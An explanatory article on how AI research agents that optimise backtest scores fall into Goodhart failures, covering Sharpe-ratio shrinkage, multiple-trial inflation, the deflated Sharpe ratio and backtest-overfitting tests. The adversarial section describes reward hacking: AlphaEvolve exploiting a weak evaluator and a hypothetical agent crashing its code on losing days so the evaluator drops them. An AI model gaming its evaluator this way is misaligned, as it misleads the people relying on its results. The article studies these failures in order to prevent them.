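# Goodhart failures in AI research agents that optimise backtest statistics

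## Backtests, research agents and the difference between a score and a signal

A trading strategy is a rule for what to buy and sell, and when. A backtest simulates how such a rule would have performed on past market data. Investors rely on backtests because simulating ten years of trading can take minutes, while a live trial would take ten years. AI systems now do much of this work. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes, tests and revises strategies with little human input. It can run hundreds of backtests unattended and keep whatever scores best.

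Investors want a signal, which is a real regularity in the data that keeps predicting returns outside the sample where it was found. A backtest score is only a proxy for a signal, so a search that pushes hard to raise the score can find strategies that score well but contain no signal.

### One strategy, from prices to a score

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses a popular trading rule called crossing moving averages as an example. Under this rule, an investor owns a stock whenever its average price over the last *m* days exceeds its average over the last *n* days, where *m* is smaller than *n*. The rule assumes that the price is rising when the shorter average is above the longer one. Eight days of invented prices, with *m* = 2 and *n* = 3, can illustrate the rule. Comparing the two averages at each close determines whether the investor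 owns the stock the next day.

| Day | Closing price | 2-day average | 3-day average | Position during the day | Strategy's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | | |
| 2 | 101 | 100.5 | | | |
| 3 | 103 | 102.0 | 101.3 | | |
| 4 | 106 | 104.5 | 103.3 | stock | +2.91% |
| 5 | 107 | 106.5 | 105.3 | stock | +0.94% |
| 6 | 104 | 105.5 | 105.7 | stock | −2.80% |
| 7 | 103 | 103.5 | 104.7 | cash | 0 |
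| 8 | 102 | 102.5 | 103.0 | cash | 0 |

The strategy gains 0.97% over the five trading days, whereas holding the stock would have lost 0.97%. The simulation assumes that the buyer gets the closing price, pays no commission and does not move the market by buying.

To compare strategies, researchers summarise the column of returns with a few statistics. The most common is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. With a risk-free rate of zero, the toy strategy has an average daily return of 0.21% and a standard deviation of 2.06%, which gives a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.10. Multiplying by the square root of the number of trading days in a year (252) gives an annual ratio of 1.6. The US stock market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.49 between 1976 and 2017, so the toy strategy's ratio, calculated from five days of made-up prices, is about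 three times the market's.

Drawdown is the fall from a strategy's highest value to a later low. Here 100 dollars grow to 103.9 and then shrink to 101.0, a drawdown of 2.8%. Turnover is the share of the portfolio traded in a period. The toy strategy buys once and sells once with all its money, so its turnover over five days is 200%, counting both the purchase and the sale. A cost of 0.1% per trade would take away about a fifth of the gain.

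Some agents search for forecasts and leave the trading rule unchanged. Their usual score is the information coefficient (IC), the correlation between predicted and realised returns across assets. Suppose a model predicts returns of +2%, +1%, −1% and −2% for four stocks, which then return +1%, −1%, +2% and −2%. The IC is 0.3, which would be extraordinary if sustained over time in a real market of hundreds of stocks. In *MadEvolve*, a study of AI-driven search applied to Bitcoin trading, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for a meaningful forecast at an R² of 1–3%. R² is the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains, and 1–3% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.10 to 0.17.

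All these numbers depend on which period of history the simulation covers. The design window, or in-sample data, is the data a researcher or agent uses to find and choose strategies. The holdout, or out-of-sample data, is kept out of the search and used to test the final choice. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes an open-source research loop that splits its data by date. In one set of tests, the design window ran from January 2024 to early February 2026, with an earlier part for discovery and a later part for validation, and the holdout ran from then until August 2026. A language model proposed a rule for selling same-day options on QQQ, a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation but only 0.26 on the holdout, and Zhang rejected it.

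### The research loop and its origin

In a basic research loop, an agent proposes a change to the current strategy, and an evaluator, the code and data that turn a candidate into a score, runs the changed version. The agent keeps the change if the score improves, discards it if not, and then starts again. Zhang's system is stricter and admits a candidate only if it meets a whole set of pass-or-fail conditions. Every strategy variant that the evaluator scores on the data counts as one trial, whether or not anyone reports it. In MadEvolve, built by Kvasiuk and colleagues, a language model receives the code of an earlier strategy, its results and a few other good or unusual programs, and returns a patch or a complete rewrite. A minute-by-minute simulation of Bitcoin trading then computes the profit after estimated market impact, the price movement that the trades themselves cause. The scored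 program goes into a database that later rounds draw from.

This design comes from mathematics. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The user writes a function that scores any candidate. The system shows a language model two of the better programs so far, the model writes a new one, and the evaluator scores it and stores it if it runs correctly. Using on the order of a million samples, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any previously known.

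FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of code instead of a single function. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind announced, among other results, a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, an improvement on an algorithm from 1969. The company recommended the system for fields where progress "can be clearly and systematically measured". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from the language model, where FunSearch used millions.

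In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published the version that made the loop popular outside mathematics, a small program in which an agent improves the training of a language model overnight. The agent may edit one file, which holds the model and its training procedure, while a second file, with the data preparation and the evaluation, stays fixed (Karpathy, 2026, *autoresearch*). Each experiment trains for exactly five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred in a night. The score is validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in one two-day run and found 20 improvements. According to Karpathy, an agent swarm could take on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

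A backtest is certainly efficient to evaluate.

### Why a lower loss usually counts and a better backtest often does not

An improvement in a research agent's score matters only if it would appear again on fresh data, and machine learning and finance differ a great deal in how likely that is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of autoresearch to a reward that is "scalar and unambiguous", since validation loss either went down or it did not. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a Sharpe ratio is also a single number that clearly rises or doesn't.

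In mathematics the score can be the goal itself. A set of 512 points with no three in a line is a discovery no matter how many attempts failed before it. In machine learning the score is an estimate, but usually a good one, because validation text is plentiful and resembles the text the model will later process. An experimenter who doubts a result can train again from another random start or measure the loss on new text. Karpathy's 20 improvements passed a harder test. Kahn writes that applying them together to a larger model cut its training time by 11%. But *MAGNET* (2026), which describes a similar loop for building specialised models, warns that reusing one evaluation set across many versions can overfit a model to that set, and recommends a separate test set for the final report.

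In markets the same worry moves from the margin to the centre, and the main reason is noise. Bailey and colleagues give the sampling error of an estimated annual Sharpe ratio. If SR is the true ratio, *q* the number of returns per year and *y* the number of years of data, the estimate has a standard error of about

√[(1 + SR²/2*q*) / *y*].

For a worthless strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the standard error is 1/√*y*. One year of data gives a standard error of 1, so a Sharpe ratio of 1 after a year is unremarkable for such a strategy. The toy strategy had five days of data. The formula is only a rough guide for so short a sample, but it gives a standard error of about 7, much larger than the estimated ratio of 1.6.

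Estimating a Sharpe ratio more precisely requires more years of data. Measuring a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, so that the typical estimate is two standard errors above zero, takes about 16 years. Using hourly instead of daily returns does not shorten this, because *q* drops out of the formula for a strategy with no merit. A machine-learning researcher can collect another million pages of text, but nobody can draw a second sample of 2008, and new market data accumulates only as time passes.

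The formula also assumes that every return comes from the same distribution, which is optimistic. Kvasiuk and colleagues point out that market data are non-stationary (the patterns change over time) and reflexive (trading on a pattern tends to erode it). A 16-year record may therefore cover several different markets, some of which no longer exist. The loop adds a further problem, because the best of many noisy scores will look good even if every candidate is worthless.

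Zhang concludes that a backtest that improves the metric is "by default" an artefact, whether of overfitting, leaked information, missing costs or a rising market. Evidence from human-designed strategies is consistent with this. Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies from Quantopian, an online platform for amateur and professional strategy designers. In their abstract, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Quantopian's Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*, they report that backtest statistics such as the Sharpe ratio predicted later performance with an R² below 0.025.

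Kvasiuk and colleagues argue against the strongest version of this pessimism. A language model was trained on the financial literature, so it does not propose rules at random, and if that knowledge is useful, performance on unseen data should rise along with the score instead of staying flat. They also separate forecasting from execution, which turns a given forecast into orders. A change to the execution code often has a large and immediate effect on simulated profit, so noise hides less of it. The danger in execution is that the agent tunes its code to the simulator's assumptions about costs and fills. Both points seem right, but they leave the burden of proof where Zhang puts it. Only unseen data can show whether a model's proposals are better than random, because the score on the design window would rise either way.

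### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a regularity found in past data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to proxies, which are measures that people optimise in place of what they want.

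Goodhart had in mind an economy in which people change their behaviour when the authorities act on a regularity. An agent that studies 2019 prices in 2026 cannot change them, so a backtest has no such reaction. During the search, the backtest score fails as a proxy for other reasons, mainly because selection favours candidates with scores inflated by luck, which is one of the four forms of Goodhart's law that later writers distinguish. Other traders can react only once real money is traded on the strategy.

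It therefore helps to distinguish the score, the signal and future profit. One of Zhang's experiments shows how rules can score well without a signal. Of 232 simple rules tested on eight exchange-traded funds, four passed the discovery stage. All four used the price change over the previous 20 days, but some bought after a fall and others after a rise. A condition carries no information if its opposite works equally well. The funds had risen during the discovery window, so any rule that bought them often enough made money. Three of the four rules went on to validation, where they failed every performance test.

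A signal may not be profitable. Zhang also found that stocks with a large share of their trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse over the next 1, 5 and 20 days, with a negative IC in every calendar year from 2021 to 2026. Zhang presents this as a research finding, not a strategy. For a trader to profit from it, the pattern would have to persist, be large enough to cover trading costs, and not be erased by the trader's own orders or those of others who have noticed it. Making money also doesn't prove that a signal exists, since someone who bought stocks at random before a good year would have made money too.

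An agent that optimises only the score has no reason to respect these distinctions. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It occurs even in mathematics, where Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit an evaluator that checked a condition only at selected points. The trading counterpart is a degenerate strategy, which earns a high score through some feature of the score or the test rather than through a signal.

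## Four forms of Goodhart's law in a research loop

A backtest score can mislead because the strategy was lucky, the search has moved outside the conditions the simulator describes, trading changes the market, or the strategy exploits the test. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call these failures regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial in their general taxonomy, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They imagine a decision-maker who cannot observe the goal, so accepts every option whose proxy exceeds some threshold. A research loop works much like this, with the backtest score as the proxy. The four failures often occur together but need different remedies.

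### Regressional: the score contains luck

Selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable because every inexact measure has such a difference. However, the size of the difference is easy to estimate.

Let *V* be a strategy's true Sharpe ratio and *U* its backtested one, with

*U* = *V* + error.

Suppose that the true ratios of all candidates average zero, that the error also averages zero, and that the two are independent. The best estimate of *V* from *U* has the form *kU*, where *k* minimises the average squared miss, E[(*V* − *kU*)²]. The minimum lies at *k* = cov(*U*, *V*) / var(*U*). Since the error is independent of *V*, the covariance is simply var(*V*), and var(*U*) is var(*V*) + var(error). If both quantities are normally distributed, *kU* is also the average true ratio among strategies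 with score *U*:

E[*V* given *U*] = *U* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(error)).

The shrinkage factor is the fraction of the variance in observed Sharpe ratios that comes from differences in true ones. Suppose true Sharpe ratios have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 across candidates. A four-year backtest has a standard error of about 0.5, so the factor is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or 0.26. A strategy with an observed Sharpe ratio of 2.0 then has an expected true ratio of about 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so nearly three quarters of the observed ratio is expected to be luck.

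The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of true ratios. With a spread of 0.1, the same backtest implies a true ratio of 0.08, and with a spread of 1.0 it implies 1.6. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions about a strategy from the same backtest because they have different views of how good such strategies usually are.

If all candidates have equally long histories, shrinkage lowers every score in the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same and the highest score is still the best choice. With unequal histories, the ranking can change. A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over ten years shrinks to 0.71, while a ratio of 2.0 over four years shrinks to 0.53. A loop that compares raw scores would wrongly keep the four-year strategy.

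*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" This requires knowing the spread of true ratios, which can be estimated from the scores. The observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance, so the shrinkage factor equals 1 − var(error) / var(*U*). The James–Stein estimator, a classical statistical method, works in nearly the same way, but shrinks scores towards their average instead of towards zero. In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) simulated searches over 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies, picked the one with the highest Sharpe ratio each time, and compared several estimates of its true ratio. James–Stein was almost unbiased and had the smallest errors when true ratios followed a normal distribution, but was somewhat too optimistic when they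 followed a uniform or two-valued distribution.

This calculation needs the scores of the rejected candidates as well as the winner's. A loop that saves only its best candidates loses the data needed to work out how far to discount their scores. This is one reason to keep a trial ledger, a record of every candidate the search has scored.

Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, apply the same formula to about 170 published predictors of US stock returns. They use each predictor's *t*-statistic, which is its average return divided by its standard error, so luck alone would produce a variance of 1. Among larger stocks after 2005, the observed variance was 1.09. The shrinkage factor is therefore 0.08, and the best predictor's return falls from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. Shrinking towards the average predictor instead of zero would leave 0.13%. Chen and Welch prefer zero because journals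 chose to publish predictors that had worked, which inflates the average.

### Extremal: the search leaves familiar ground

A proxy can track the goal well over the range where people have observed both, and badly beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. A simple approximation of their relationship may hold only in that range, or a different process may apply past some boundary.

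Trading costs give an example of a failing approximation. Suppose a strategy earns 0.3% per trade before costs and the simulator charges 0.1% whatever the size of the order. Simulated profit then grows in proportion to order size. But suppose the true cost is 0.1% plus 0.05 percentage points for each 1% of the day's trading volume that the order takes up. Real profit then peaks when orders reach 2% of daily volume and falls to zero at 4%. A search that maximises simulated dollar profit will increase order size past both points. Borrowing gives an example of a boundary. A strategy that trades with borrowed money may behave as simulated until a loss is large enough that the broker forces a sale, which many simulators leave out.

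Extreme scores are also suspicious in themselves, because the normal distribution is a poor description of everything that can go wrong in a backtest. Sampling noise rarely adds more than one or two points to a four-year Sharpe ratio. A programming fault can add thirty. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand has such a fault, and that the errors of faulty candidates have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.5. With all else as before, the expected true ratio becomes:

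| Observed Sharpe ratio | Expected true ratio, sampling noise only | Expected true ratio, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 3.0 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Up to a score of about 2, the rare faults hardly matter. Above that, a higher score is a worse sign, because a fault becomes a more likely explanation than merit. Uniform shrinkage cannot fix this because it leaves the incorrect ranking unchanged.

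The general theory concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens to *V* as the threshold for accepting *U* rises without limit. If the error has light tails, like a normal distribution, the average *V* of accepted candidates keeps rising, as long as *V* has no upper bound. In the "catastrophic" case, where the error has heavy tails and *V* has sufficiently lighter ones, that average falls back to the average of all candidates, so selection achieves nothing. The results differ because a very high *U* usually comes from a fairly large *V* and a fairly large error when tails are light, but from a single enormous error when the error's tails are heavy.

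*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives conditions for an even worse outcome. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The table shows a similar decline, although a mixture of two normal distributions is not strictly heavy-tailed and only resembles a heavy-tailed distribution over realistic scores.

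These theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice. They studied language models trained on a learned reward, and the two reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed scores. That result offers little reassurance about backtests, where the large errors come from faults in code and data. Zhang cites an experiment in which Gençay planted a strategy with look-ahead, meaning that it used information not available at the simulated time of the trade. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed two standard statistical checks for overfitting. The shrinkage formula above would still give an estimate of about 9 for its true ratio, though a person who knows markets would reject the strategy at once.

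### Causal: trading changes the price

In the causal form, acting on a relationship alters it. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of someone who studies wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one place slows the wind, so the original measurements no longer apply, even though they and the theory behind them were correct.

Suppose a backtest finds that a stock tends to rise by 1% on the last trading day of each month. An investor who buys the day before pushes the price up a day early. As others do the same, the rise comes earlier and shrinks until it no longer covers the cost of trading. This decline begins only with real trades, whether by the investor or by others who found the pattern first.

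The best evidence comes from academic finance. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 published studies. For each predictor, they formed a portfolio that bought the stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short those with the worst. They then compared the portfolios' returns over three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its sample and its publication, and the years after publication. The effect of luck in the original sample should disappear as soon as that sample ends, while the effect of investors reading the study should appear mostly after publication.

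The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as an upper bound on the effect of luck, because some traders learn about a study before it appears. They estimate that informed trading removed the remaining 32 percentage points. Other findings support this reading. Trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication, and so did the difference in short selling between the two sides of the portfolios. Returns fell less for portfolios of stocks that were illiquid or otherwise costly to trade.

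A loss to luck of at most 26% is much smaller than the 74% in the four-year example, and sample length can explain most of the difference. The original studies covered 27 years on average. For that length, with the same assumed spread of 0.3, the formula gives a factor of 0.71, or a loss of 29%. The match is partly coincidence because the spread is an assumption, but it suggests that losses to luck will be far larger in a loop with a short design window than they have been in academic finance.

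More recent data show a larger total decline. Chen and Welch find that the median return of about 200 published predictors was 0.48% a month across all stocks through 2005, and 0.07% afterwards among the larger stocks that most institutions can trade. Only part of this drop is a change over time, because the two figures also cover different stocks. Among larger stocks, the median was already only 0.26% through 2005, and across all stocks it was 0.19% afterwards. Trading costs would wipe out the remaining return. Chen and Welch conclude that the predictors were real and that investors have since traded most of them away.

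It is less certain how much of the decline comes from investors copying published strategies. Trading became much cheaper and faster over the same decades, which Chen and Welch count as a separate force that helped investors remove patterns, published or not. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that a falling return is not enough to identify crowding, meaning too many investors in the same trade. The comparison around publication dates is stronger evidence than a falling return alone, but it measures an average over many predictors and traders, and cannot forecast how fast a particular strategy will fade.

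The practical danger is that a research agent will rediscover published predictors, since a language model trained on the finance literature is likely to propose variants of them. If the design window includes years before publication, the backtest will include profits that have since disappeared. A holdout from the same early years would confirm the pattern without revealing that the profits are gone.

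### Adversarial: the optimiser works against the test

The first three forms can occur when everyone involved wants the same thing, but the adversarial form involves a second agent with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, possibly a legend, from colonial India. In the story, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it, which the authorities had not considered.

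A research loop that rewards only the score gives an agent a reason to exploit flaws in the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator skips any day on which the strategy's code crashes, which is a sensible way to handle occasional missing data. An agent could write code that crashes whenever the day's trades have lost money. The evaluator would then drop every losing day, and the Sharpe ratio would be very high. Testing this degenerate strategy on more years of price data would not expose the problem, because the same trick works on every sample.

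A blind search could stumble on the same flaw, so the symptom alone does not prove intent, but the search would be slower. Random changes to a trading rule may never produce a well-timed crash, whereas an agent that can read the evaluator's code may find the flaw in one attempt. An agent that can edit the code does not need an existing flaw. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says that adversarial effects were not expected in its early experiments on language models and learned rewards, because the models were too weak for such strategies. It also warns that its results might break down once models become capable of them.

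### Three formal results and how far they reach

Three theoretical papers examine when optimising a proxy is safe. They all cover proxies that are misspecified rather than noisy, so none replaces the shrinkage calculation.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

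If the robot can act at random, that second proxy fails too. Always cleaning the attic but never the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic 90% of the time, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the available policies include all random mixtures, or any set that allows small continuous changes in every direction, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. If the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

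The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a total reward that adds up step by step. The theorem does not strictly apply to a Sharpe ratio, which is not additive because it divides by a standard deviation. Most strategies can also hold any fraction of their capital in an asset, which resembles the continuous case more than the finite one. The more hopeful finite result would cover a loop that chooses from a fixed list of rules, but knowing that a safe proxy exists does not help anyone find it without knowing the true reward. Noise also makes the definition almost impossible to satisfy. If two strategies' true Sharpe ratios differ by 0.3 and each four-year backtest has an independent error of 0.5, the backtests rank them in the wrong order about one time in three. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition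 arguably too strict.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and trained policies on proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. In their geometric explanation, each policy corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid, and each reward function to a direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to bend, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

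This suggests stopping early. Each bend reduces the proxy's gain per unit of distance travelled. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, stopping when that gain falls below sin θ times the proxy's magnitude guarantees that the true reward has not begun to fall. The rule prevented every such fall in the experiments, but the average loss of reward from stopping early ranged from 10% to 44% across environments.

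A strategy search can also stop early, but without the guarantee. The rule requires a trustworthy bound on the angle between backtested and future profit, and nobody has one. If the bound is wrong, stopping early may do no better than optimising to the end. The theory also assumes that the optimiser has the proxy's exact expected value and follows a fairly smooth path, whereas a language model jumps from one program to another and receives only noisy scores. Diminishing gains are a reasonable warning sign in a research loop, but they don't provide a proven stopping point.

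Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow from the economics of incomplete contracts, which studies what happens when an employer can pay only for the measurable parts of a job. They assume that quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited. In their model, the agent gives each unmeasured dimension a fraction of its true weight and each measured dimension the same fraction plus a bonus from the evaluation, so it puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the user would want.

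The model predicts that a loop that scores only the Sharpe ratio will neglect whatever the ratio omits, such as how much money the strategy can handle or whether it depends on one lucky year. This is plausible and useful as a checklist, though it follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The model doesn't include sampling error, so it can't account for strategies that score well by luck.

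Wang and Huang also argue that hacking grows more severe, without bound, as agents acquire more tools, because the number of ways tools can interact grows faster than anyone's capacity to evaluate them. Their proof shows that the evaluated share of quality falls towards zero, but it doesn't show that the harm increases, and in their own model the harm can shrink. For example, an agent might divide its effort among 100 equally valuable dimensions, where the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and give half its weight to the evaluation and half to the true goal. If the evaluation covers 50 dimensions, the user loses about 5% of the achievable value. If it covers only one, the loss is about 0.5%, because the agent still divides almost all its effort equally among the other 99. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the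 evaluation itself.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Form | Symptom in a backtest | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The chosen strategy does worse on new data from the start, most of all when its history is short | Shrink scores using the spread of all trials; use more years of data |
| Extremal | The score is far above anything credible, or the best candidate sits at the edge of the permitted order size or borrowing | Limit strategies to the range where the simulator is accurate; treat outliers as suspected faults |
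| Causal | The strategy works on unseen past data but fades after publication or once real money follows it | Model market impact; test on years after publication; start with small live trades |
| Adversarial | The profit disappears when an independent evaluator runs the same strategy | Keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach; rerun winners on separate code |

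## How choosing the best of many trials inflates a backtest

The shrinkage formula estimates how much of a score is luck, but it requires an estimate of how much true ability varies among the candidates. A more sceptical approach is to assume that every strategy in the search is worthless and calculate the best score expected from luck alone. If the winner of a real search doesn't clearly beat that figure, its score is weak evidence of a signal.

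### The best of *N* worthless strategies

Suppose a search tests *N* independent strategies, each with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on one year of data. Each estimated ratio is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bailey and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to approximate the expected value of the highest of the *N* draws.

Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that one draw falls below *x*, and let *a* = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) be the level that a draw exceeds with probability 1/*N*. For 100 draws, *a* is 2.33, and on average one draw exceeds it. The level that a draw exceeds with a probability smaller by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) is Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*Ne*), or 2.68 for 100 draws. Call the distance between the two levels *b*, here 0.35. The normal tail falls almost exponentially over this range, so a draw exceeds *a* + *bx* with a probability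 of about e⁻ˣ/*N*. The probability that all *N* draws stay below *a* + *bx* is therefore about

(1 − e⁻ˣ/*N*)ᴺ ≈ exp(−e⁻ˣ).

This is the Gumbel distribution, whose mean is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ ≈ 0.577. The expected maximum is *a* + γ*b*, or

*K*(*N*) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*Ne*).

For 100 strategies, this gives 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53. With *y* years of data, the standard error is 1/√*y*, so the expected best Sharpe ratio is *K*(*N*)/√*y*.

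| Independent trials | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Expected best, 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.97 |

Much of the inflation comes from the first ten trials. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 raises the expected best result by a factor of only about 1.5. An agent can run the extra trials in days, but offsetting that increase takes 2.3 times as many years of data.

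Bailey and colleagues rearrange the formula to give a minimum backtest length, the number of years of data needed to keep the expected best Sharpe ratio among *N* worthless strategies from exceeding a chosen level. If that level is 1, two years of data allow about 7 independent trials and five years allow 45. An agent running about twelve experiments an hour, the pace of Karpathy's loop, would use up those 45 trials in under four hours.

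They also tried such a search on random data, using 1,000 daily prices (about four years' worth) generated from a random walk. They looked for the best monthly trading rule by varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% probability that the true ratio was below zero.

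If the 8,800 combinations had been independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is closer to what 100 independent trials would produce. The gap arises because two rules that enter on neighbouring days hold nearly the same positions, so chance affects their returns in much the same way. One simulation gives only a rough idea of the gap's size.

The best strategy found by searching through noise should, on average, earn nothing on new data. It can do worse if performance tends to return to a long-run level, because a lucky stretch then makes a poor one more likely. Bailey and colleagues simulated this case, and the strategies with the highest Sharpe ratios in the first half of the data tended to have the lowest in the second.

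### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test. It first sets a threshold,

SR₀ = √*V* × *K*(*N*),

where *N* is the number of trials and *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. It then measures how far the winner lies above the threshold:

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* × SR + (*k* − 1)/4 × SR²) ].

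SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per observation, for example per day instead of per year, and *T* is the number of returns. The denominator corrects for non-normal returns. Skewness, *s*, is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and kurtosis, *k*, is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, when extreme returns are frequent. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both make the Sharpe ratio of a successful strategy less certain and so lower the DSR. With a single trial there is no selection, so the threshold is zero.

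*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a programming tutorial, gives the inputs for an example. A search of 100 trials, whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5, finds a strategy with a ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The calculation runs as follows:

- The winner's daily ratio is 2.5 / √252 = 0.157.
- The threshold is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79 a year, or 0.113 a day.
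- The numerator is (0.157 − 0.113) × √1,249, or 1.58 before rounding.
- The denominator is √(1 + 3 × 0.157 + 2.25 × 0.157²) = 1.24.
- The DSR is Φ(1.58 / 1.24) = Φ(1.28) = 0.90.

This falls short of 0.95, the usual requirement. With the same variance, the strategy would have scored 0.99 after 10 trials and 0.64 after 1,000. Without correction for the search, it would have scored above 0.9999.

A DSR of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would score lower than this one 90% of the time. This is not the probability that the strategy is good. Calculating that would again require an assumption about how common good strategies are.

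The 0.95 requirement is also stricter than a 5% false-positive rate. The threshold is already the score that the best trial would reach on average by luck, and the winner must beat it by another 1.64 standard errors. If 100 independent strategies are all worthless and their returns are normal, the best of them passes only about 0.15% of the time. The test will therefore reject many strategies with a real but moderate edge.

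### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, developed a method that needs no formula for the noise. They say that a selection has overfitted if the strategy that wins on one part of the data ranks below the median on the rest. A single holdout could test this, but one unusual stretch of history might decide the result. Their procedure instead uses many splits of the same data:

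1. Put the returns of all *N* trials in a table, with one column for each trial and one row for each day.
2. Cut the rows into 16 consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Take eight blocks as the training half and the other eight as the test half. There are 12,870 ways to do this, and the procedure goes through all of them.
4. In each split, find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio in the training half. Rank it among all *N* trials in the test half, counting from the worst, and divide the rank by *N* + 1 to get ω.
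5. Compute λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative if the winner ranks below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

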